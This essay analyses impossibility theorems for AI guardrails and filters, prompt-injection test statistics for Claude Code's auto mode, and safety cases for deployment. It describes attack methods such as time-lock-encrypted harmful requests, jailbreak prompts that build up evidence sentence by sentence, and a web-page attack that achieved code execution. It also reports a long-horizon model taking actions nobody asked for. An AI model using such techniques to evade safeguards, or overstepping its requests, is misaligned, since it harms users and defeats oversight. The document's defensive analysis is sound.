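A proof that some input defeats a defence doesn't show that an attacker can find that input easily, or that ordinary users will often meet it. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key can always be decrypted by guessing the key, but an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. By contrast, an attacker who knows the weights of the linear cat-and-dog classifier can make it fail with one short calculation, even though it practically never fails under random noise.

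### NIST's argument from Gödel

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every truth about whole numbers. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, applies this to AI guardrails. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a version of the theorem by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, whereas a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. The argument has five steps:

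1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Choose a length, say a million bits. There are only finitely many programs of that length or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For all but finitely many blocked prompts $x$, it is therefore true that every program that prints $x$ is longer than a million bits.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some $x$. Someone could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then prints that $x$.
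4. This search program can be short. It has to contain the number one million, which takes 20 bits. If the rest of it takes 100,000 bits, its length is 100,020 bits.
5. The search program would then have printed $x$ with far fewer than a million bits, just after the checker accepted a proof that no program could. A checker that accepts only true statements can therefore never verify such a proof for any $x$.

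The same trick works in English. The phrase "the first number that needs more than twelve words to describe" has only eleven words, so it cannot describe the number it seems to describe.

The argument is sound up to this point, but Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow. The unprovable statement concerns how long a program must be to print a prompt. A guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, and it can do that without any information about such programs. Vassilev also takes every $x$ from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrail has already stopped the prompt in question.

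A guardrail that refuses every prompt shows a gap in the argument. It blocks infinitely many prompts, and no checker can prove the statement about program length for any of them, yet no attack gets through. The same is true of some useful guardrails. Suppose a museum's assistant answers fifty listed questions and refuses everything else. All five steps apply to its guardrail, but no unlisted prompt reaches the model. The third step also assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts, which is possible only if a program can apply the policy.

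Vassilev proves a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. There are finitely many such prompts, so a table with the right decision for each one would be a perfect guardrail. Nobody could build that table or, as Vassilev rightly points out, test all those prompts, but that is because there are too many of them, which has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem.

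Vassilev published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June. In the announcement, he says that a fixed list of guardrails can never withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish this, but NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks is still well supported, because adaptive attackers got past all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

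Vassilev also gives a reason that doesn't depend on Gödel. A request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief, and its wording may not show which. He adds that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. NIST therefore wants attacks to require more resources than attackers have, a goal that makes sense only if a weakness can exist and still be hard to find.

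### Policies that no program can apply exactly

A claim close to Vassilev's does have a valid proof. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a guard can block every forbidden output of a language model and let every permitted one through. Assuming that the model can produce any finite text, they prove that such an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program can correctly determine in finite time whether any given text breaks the policy.

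An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would ever delete a file. A program might run a long calculation and delete the file only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every calculation, whether it will finish.

If a policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the guard. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a developer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard for an undecidable policy can still block every forbidden text, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones.

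A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Similarly, there are infinitely many square numbers, but only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square, and the share keeps falling after that. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum above zero for the average error rate. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect enforcement for such a policy, but not a guard that errs once in a billion outputs.

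The theorem also assumes that the guard must judge a text in advance. A *monitor* that watches a program run and can stop each action has an easier task, because it can refuse a delete command when the program issues it rather than predict whether the program will ever delete a file. Amer and colleagues prove that exact enforcement is possible in this case, which supports designs such as CaMeL that check an agent's actions in ordinary software.

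### Filters that rewrite prompts smoothly

Some defences filter prompts by rewriting suspicious ones before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such filter can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at once. *Continuous* means that similar prompts produce similar rewrites, *utility-preserving* that every safe prompt is left unchanged, and *complete* that every prompt is safe after the rewrite.

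The simplest case has one dimension. Let each prompt be a number $x$ from 0 to 1, let its risk equal $x$, and call it safe if the risk is below 0.5. The filter $D$ must leave safe prompts alone, so

$$D(0.49) = 0.49, \qquad D(0.499) = 0.499, \qquad D(0.4999) = 0.4999,$$

and so on. These inputs get as close to 0.5 as one likes, and so do the outputs. A continuous filter cannot jump at the end of such a sequence, so $D(0.5)$ has to be 0.5. That prompt passes through unchanged with a risk of 0.5, which is not below the threshold.

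The general proof applies the same idea in more dimensions. It assumes that the space of prompts is connected, so that one can move from a safe prompt to an unsafe one without a gap. Any such path crosses the boundary of the safe region, and a continuous filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave the prompts on that boundary unchanged.

This failure can be very small. Suppose the filter replaces every $x$ above 0.5 with $1 - x$, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. The filter is continuous and makes every unsafe prompt safe except 0.5. If real harm starts only at a risk of 0.6, the failure at 0.5 does no harm. Bhatt and colleagues themselves recommend setting the threshold so that whatever happens at the boundary is harmless.

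The theorem does not apply to a discontinuous filter. If $D$ maps everything from 0.5 upwards to 0, every prompt ends up safe, and the prompts that were already safe are unchanged. Many real filters work this way, because they either block a prompt or let it through.

Real prompts are also separate strings of characters, so the space of prompts is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can always draw a continuous surface through the measured risks of real prompts, and that the theorem applies to this surface. But the boundary point that the filter leaves unchanged may lie between real prompts and correspond to no actual text. For a finite set of prompts, they prove only that a complete filter which preserves utility must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces an attack with a harmless question is designed to do this.

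They also prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe when the risk rises steeply at the boundary and the filter can lower it only slowly. To test this, they measured how GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 grid cells with results, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated filters that move prompts from one cell to another. A smooth filter, built to meet the theorem's conditions, left most of the unsafe cells unsafe, including the three that the theorem predicted would stay so. A filter that could make a prompt jump up to eight cells left none unsafe. For GPT-5 Mini, no cell exceeded the threshold of 0.5 even without a filter, so the theorem did not apply.

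Bhatt and colleagues state that their results do not cover changes made in training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review. The theorem therefore counts against relying on one kind of add-on, but does not settle how safe a developer can make the model.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that only accept or reject. A company usually wants its filter to be much faster than its model, because otherwise every request would cost about twice as much. They prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are some models for which no filter that much faster than the model can work.

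A time-lock puzzle takes a known amount of work to solve but very little to create. In the standard version, the solver starts from a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two primes. With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, but someone who knows the two primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by $(7-1)\times(11-1) = 60$. That remainder is 4, and $2^4 = 16$. With very large primes and a billion squarings, this shortcut takes a few thousand steps. Nobody knows how to find the answer quickly without the primes, even with many computers working at once.

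In the proof, the attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose between words. The attacker runs that program with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers, and gets a prompt that looks like the innocent ones.

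The model in the proof works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter with time for only a million squarings cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. If it accepts nearly all innocent prompts, it will accept nearly all of the attacker's too. In this setting, the attacker needs only about as much computing time as the program that writes innocent prompts.

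Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model is contrived. No company trains a chatbot to look for encrypted orders in the choice of words and take a billion steps to decode them. The theorem shows that a weaker filter cannot protect every possible model, but not how well it protects a particular one. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked just as artificial have led to real losses. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had considered theoretical.

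A filter that can interpret less than the model it protects can also fail in everyday use, without any cryptography. For example, if a large model can interpret a rare language and its small filter cannot, a user can ask in that language for something the filter would have blocked in English.

This is why the theorem supports putting judgment inside the model. Once the model has solved the puzzle, it has the harmful request in plain form and could refuse it. Refusal training, circuit breakers and probes that read a model's activations all act where that information is available, while an input filter never has it. A company could instead make the filter as capable as the model, but it would then have to ensure that the filter was trustworthy, which is the same problem it had with the model.

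Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's output, in which even a filter with more computing time than the model fails. The result relies on defining a text as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. They compare such a text to a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain groups of customers. The harm might be hard to see until someone carries out the plan. The model's own judgment may not help in such a case either, because the model, like the filter, can be unable to foresee the result.

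Neither theorem shows that developers can train a model to judge well, and neither covers safeguards that do not read text, such as a daily limit on payments.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Judgment inside the model has a theorem against it too. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved part with weight $1-\alpha$:

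$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{+}$$

Training lowers $\alpha$, but a prompt can raise it again, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever part was more likely to have written it. If each sentence of the prompt is $r$ times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one, then after $k$ sentences the odds in favour of the bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; r^{k}.$$

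If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $r$ is 10, the odds between the bad part and the rest of the model are about even after six sentences, and a thousand to one in favour of the bad part after nine. If better training lowers $\alpha$ to one in a billion, the attacker needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha$ above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad part. They extend the result to models protected by a fixed opening instruction and to attacks spread over a conversation.

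Unlike the theorem on decidable policies, this one bears on how much effort an attack takes. The proof constructs the prompt, and Wolf and colleagues used the same method to make LLaMA models misbehave. In the example, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer for ordinary users hardly delays an attacker. Better generalisation likewise does little to slow an attacker who can search.

The result depends on three conditions. The bad part must still exist, so the theorem doesn't cover behaviour that training has removed completely. Each further sentence must add, on average, at least some minimum amount of evidence for the bad part. And the prompt must be allowed to grow long enough. If the operator in the example accepted only three sentences, the bad part's share would never exceed about 0.1%. Nobody can reliably confirm that training has removed a behaviour rather than made it rare. For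 example, attackers still got harmful answers from models with circuit breakers.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a claim specifically about prompt injection. A language model turns each token into a vector, which is the same whether the token comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. In their measurements, 62% to 82% of the tokens in developers' instructions also appeared in users' messages. If the vectors from the two sources overlap, no method can identify the source from the vector alone without some errors. The stranger's text also affects the calculation that determines whether the model refuses or calls a tool.

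The last part of their proof is weaker. An instruction can be worded in endlessly many ways, and training covers only some of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model can't treat all the wordings alike, but it follows only that good results on the wordings in training don't guarantee good results on the rest. The model might still handle them all correctly, and someone might be able to prove this by analysing its parameters, as one can for the cat-and-dog classifier. A model that never calls a tool and refuses every request meets all their assumptions and still treats all wordings alike.

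In Pant and colleagues' own small test, two open models refused all five injections, although the wording of the replies changed. Their impossibility result does not cover architectures that keep instructions and data apart by construction, so it is at most an argument for using such an architecture.

### Programs written to defeat their gatekeeper

The last of these theorems comes with measurements of how often the problem arises. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. A program must never open a certain safe, and the gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

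The gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens, but it cannot confirm every case of compliance. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so approving the program would amount to proving the conjecture.

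A version of Chaitin's idea does apply to compliance. For any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for the gatekeeper's approval of that same program and opens the safe if it finds it. If the gatekeeper approved this program, the safe would open, and the gatekeeper would have approved an unsafe program. So the gatekeeper never approves it, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, even though the gatekeeper can't approve it. It is also easy to write, since it needs little more than a copy of the gatekeeper's code.

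This failure makes the gatekeeper less useful but no less safe, because the program it rejects is harmless. Vassilev's conclusion would require the opposite error, letting a harmful input through.

A time limit makes the question answerable. If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and see what happens. But no gatekeeper can be much faster than that and always be right, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that ran its program for the whole time limit was right at every limit tested, and the seven faster ones were wrong at every limit.

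Random programs were much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each for a fixed number of steps. Among the longest unsafe programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. He describes the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical". These figures apply to random code, and an AI system's programs would be different, especially if the system had a reason to get past the gatekeeper.

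A gatekeeper can be useful without judging every program correctly. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must refuse. Operating systems already do something similar with eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of the system. A verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Programmers can rewrite a rejected program in a simpler form, but a similar arrangement is harder for a chatbot, whose users expect an answer to almost any question.

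## What evidence would justify deployment?

The impossibility theorems do not rule out a model that fails very rarely. Before anyone deploys such a model where a failure would do serious harm, someone has to show how rare its failures are. How much evidence this takes depends mostly on how bad a failure would be and on whether anyone will try to cause one.

### What a test without failures proves

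Suppose a system fails on an unknown share $p$ of inputs, and a tester tries $n$ inputs chosen independently. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the tester rules out every value of $p$ for which a result this good would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

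After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes three million trials without a failure. If one of $n$ trials fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, the test inputs arise in the same way as inputs in real use, and the system doesn't change after testing. An attacker violates the second assumption by choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random.

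### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Until then, the agent normally asked the user before taking a risky action. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or contrary to the user's intent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for the change, including a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs.

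Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a prompt injection tried to cause harm such as data theft or financial fraud, and ran each one ten times per model. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode or the two other Claude models tested. If all 720 runs for a model are independent, we can be 95% confident that its attack success rate is below 3/720, or about 0.4%.

But runs of the same scenario are probably not independent. Suppose 2% of all possible scenarios succeed every time and the rest never do. Repeating a scenario then adds no information, and 72 randomly chosen scenarios have a $0.98^{72}$, or 23%, chance of including none of the successful ones. If only the scenarios count as independent, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

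The truth probably lies between these figures. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 runs are equivalent to about $720/(1+9\rho)$ independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives 131 independent runs and a bound of 2.3%. The test can't show what the correlation is, because every run had the same result.

The test also provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds to the Claude models. With no safeguards outside the model, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 runs, and chance alone could easily reduce two to none. A separate reviewer had a clearer effect in OpenAI's competing product, Codex, where an automatic review mode cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version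 of that mode by the time Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described an attack designed for Opus 5 in auto mode. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the attacker was able to run code on the user's computer in 60–80% of attempts. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the underlying counts: the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five.

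Five runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely, but enough to rule out a very low one. If an attack succeeds in three of five independent runs, its true success rate is at least about 19%, with the same 95% confidence. This is compatible with the commissioned test because Trajectory Labs estimated how often attacks of a certain kind succeed, while wunderwuzzi looked for one attack that succeeds often.

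The attack also fell partly outside what the test measured. The model took steps that seemed reasonable in an environment the attacker had prepared. Willison (2026) notes that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a malicious instruction. In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told the researcher the behaviour was working as designed.

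Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that it stops more dangerous commands than the user it replaces. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would.

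This is good evidence for choosing auto mode over routine approval, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safe enough without further protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and wunderwuzzi concludes that auto mode is no substitute for the stricter approach of running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

### How attempts add up

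Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and supporting a claim of that rate would take nearly 6,000 independent trials without a successful attack.

The table applies this to the auto-mode test. The last column assumes the true rate equals the upper bound and the attacker's attempts are no better than those in the test.

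| Assumption about the 720 runs | Equivalent independent runs | Highest success rate consistent with the test | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 720 | 0.4% | 34% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within a scenario | 131 | 2.3% | 90% |
| Only scenarios independent | 72 | 4% | 98% |

The true rates may be far lower, but a test in which no attack succeeds does not rule out a good chance of success for an attacker who keeps trying. This also applies to a browser test of Opus 5 in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The upper bound on the attack success rate in that test is 2.3% per scenario, and according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the result holds only with auto mode on.

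Repeated attempts on one target may raise the chance of success more slowly than independent attempts would, because some targets are much harder to attack than others. But an attacker who doesn't need a particular target can try many. If 10,000 agents each read a poisoned page once and the success rate is 0.4%, the attacker can expect to hijack 40 of them, whether or not the attempts are independent.

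### Failure rates in aviation and driving

For large airliners, European and American regulators require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable. Their guidance interprets this as less than one in a billion per flight hour. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

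Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a possible solution: having separate teams write several versions of a program that then vote on the output. As with layered AI safeguards, this helps much less if the versions fail together, and confirming that they fail independently at such low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

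The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to written requirements and, for the most critical software, to test every condition that can affect a decision in the program. Aviation authorities rely on this kind of evidence rather than on failure counts, and the standard assigns no failure rate to the software. Much of this evidence is unavailable for a neural network, because no written requirement corresponds to a particular parameter.

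Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars travelling at 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

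Testing is much more practical for common harms. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches them. The same fleet could cover that distance in roughly two months. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone and need other methods. Updates make the problem worse, since the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

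### What current rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must also, where appropriate, guard against threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a provider can combine a better model with a system that tolerates the model's errors.

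The article sets no maximum failure rate. It leaves providers, standards bodies and assessors to work out what is appropriate for a medical scanner or a hiring tool. The Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

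ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, covers AI components that affect safety in cars. It calls for safety requirements specific to the component, evidence about the training data, monitoring in use, and an argument that connects the evidence to the requirements. It does not set a single acceptable error rate for all components, because the acceptable rate depends on what the rest of the car does when the component fails.

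Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the probability and severity of serious harm under the EU's rules for such models and under California's frontier-AI law. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate.

### Safety cases

Where no fixed number applies, a developer can write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope matters because a model may be safe enough to draft letters but far too unreliable to send them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying safety cases to frontier AI as still at an early stage.

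OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for safety cases covering the training of its most capable models, which can already act on a company's computers while they train. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

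According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover how training prevents bad behaviour and how the developers contain and monitor the model. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

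In November the company announced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* as part of a wider process that includes a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without internet access and that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

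A safety case requires a developer to state a claim that others can challenge. The argument can still be wrong, and the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead. The dissenting report and the vetoes are meant to counter this, but at OpenAI they come from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI also began in November, in which outside assessors, including the research groups Apollo Research and METR, will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

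Tests before release can also miss failures that appear only in long use. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could work on open-ended problems for long periods. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that this persistence gave the model more chances to take actions nobody had asked for. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring before restoring access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict all of a model's behaviour. A safety case for such a model must therefore include evidence that operators will notice a failure and can withdraw the model quickly.

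### A scan reader that no one attacks

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read chest scans for tumours, and its radiologists miss 20% of them (an invented figure). Nobody gains from tampering with the scans. The hospital needs to know that, on its own patients and machines, the model will miss fewer tumours than the radiologists do without raising many more false alarms.

A hospital can test the claim that a model misses fewer than 20% of tumours by running it on past scans from 300 patients who turned out to have a tumour. If it misses 30 of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 13%, well below 20%. Current scans may differ from past ones, so the hospital can then run the model alongside its radiologists for a few months without showing them the results.

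Rare cases are harder to test. If only 12 of the 300 patients had a particular rare tumour and the model found all 12, its miss rate for that tumour could still be as high as 22%. The hospital could collect more scans of that tumour from other hospitals, or have a radiologist also read every scan until it has enough evidence.

Better generalisation directly improves this system, and measured robustness is enough to justify using it. A certificate against small pixel changes would add little, because a new scanner or a different group of patients changes the images in ways the certificate doesn't cover. A second reader limits the harm, provided the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital also has to repeat the test when it replaces a scanner or the supplier updates the model.

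### A public chatbot

A company that opens a chatbot to everyone will attract people who want it to misbehave, and they can try as often as their accounts allow. The evidence the company needs to justify deployment depends on the harm a failure could cause. If the worst likely outcome is a rude answer or a wrong recipe, a measured failure rate is enough. The company can sample conversations, estimate how often users get a bad answer, and fix the common causes.

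For instructions that could help someone kill many people, even a very low rate of successful attacks may be too high. If a chatbot resisted an attack on all 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, and the requests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate would be about 0.04%. If 10,000 people a day asked a popular chatbot for such instructions, about four would succeed each day at that rate, and people who adapt their attacks would probably do better.

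Neither rival approach fills this gap. Certificates for text don't cover everything a user can write, and limiting a model's actions doesn't stop it from producing dangerous text.

The company can still argue that its safeguards make misuse difficult enough. It would need evidence that skilled attackers, given a realistic amount of time and knowledge of the defences, rarely get a complete and accurate answer. It would also have to show that it usually detects and blocks accounts that keep trying, and that a successful attacker learns little that a search engine wouldn't provide. Adversarial training, longer reasoning and probes all support this argument by making attacks harder.

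If the company can't show this for its most dangerous subjects, it can block the public version from answering any questions on them, even though some students and scientists will be refused needlessly, and give fuller access only to people whose identity and work it has checked. If that still leaves too much risk, for instance because attackers keep extracting knowledge the public model still has, the company should not release the model.

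### An agent that can send payments

For the assistant that pays a company's invoices, the harm can be measured in money and happens only through payments. Suppose the company's account holds €2 million, fraudsters make 100 attempts a year, and each has a 0.05% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is then about 5% a year. If one success can empty the account, the expected loss is nearly €100,000 a year. Training that halves the success rate would roughly halve the expected loss, but the company could still lose the full €2 million in one day.

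A more useful claim for the company is that no failure of the model can cost more than a stated amount. The bank limits payments to €1,000 a day, and an employee checks every payment weekly without relying on the assistant, so a fraudster can take at most about €7,000 before someone notices.

The evidence that payments will stay within the limit concerns ordinary software. Someone has to show that the bank enforces the limit when two payments arrive at once or when an invoice is in another currency, and that the assistant can't raise the limit itself. A computer-checked proof is realistic because the rule only compares a running total with a fixed number. A design such as CaMeL can also guarantee that text in an invoice won't introduce new actions.

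The limit doesn't solve the problem of large invoices. If a supplier legitimately bills €80,000, a person has to approve the payment, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people who approve requests all day catch few of the bad ones. The company can require approval only for large payments, so that requests stay rare. It can also have the clerk check the invoice against the original order instead of relying on the assistant's summary, and confirm any change of bank details by calling a number already on file.

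The company still benefits from improving the model. A better assistant pays more genuine invoices correctly, sends fewer doubtful ones to the clerk, and loses the €7,000 less often. The company can measure these improvements with ordinary tests, and it can tolerate measurement errors because they don't affect its largest possible loss.
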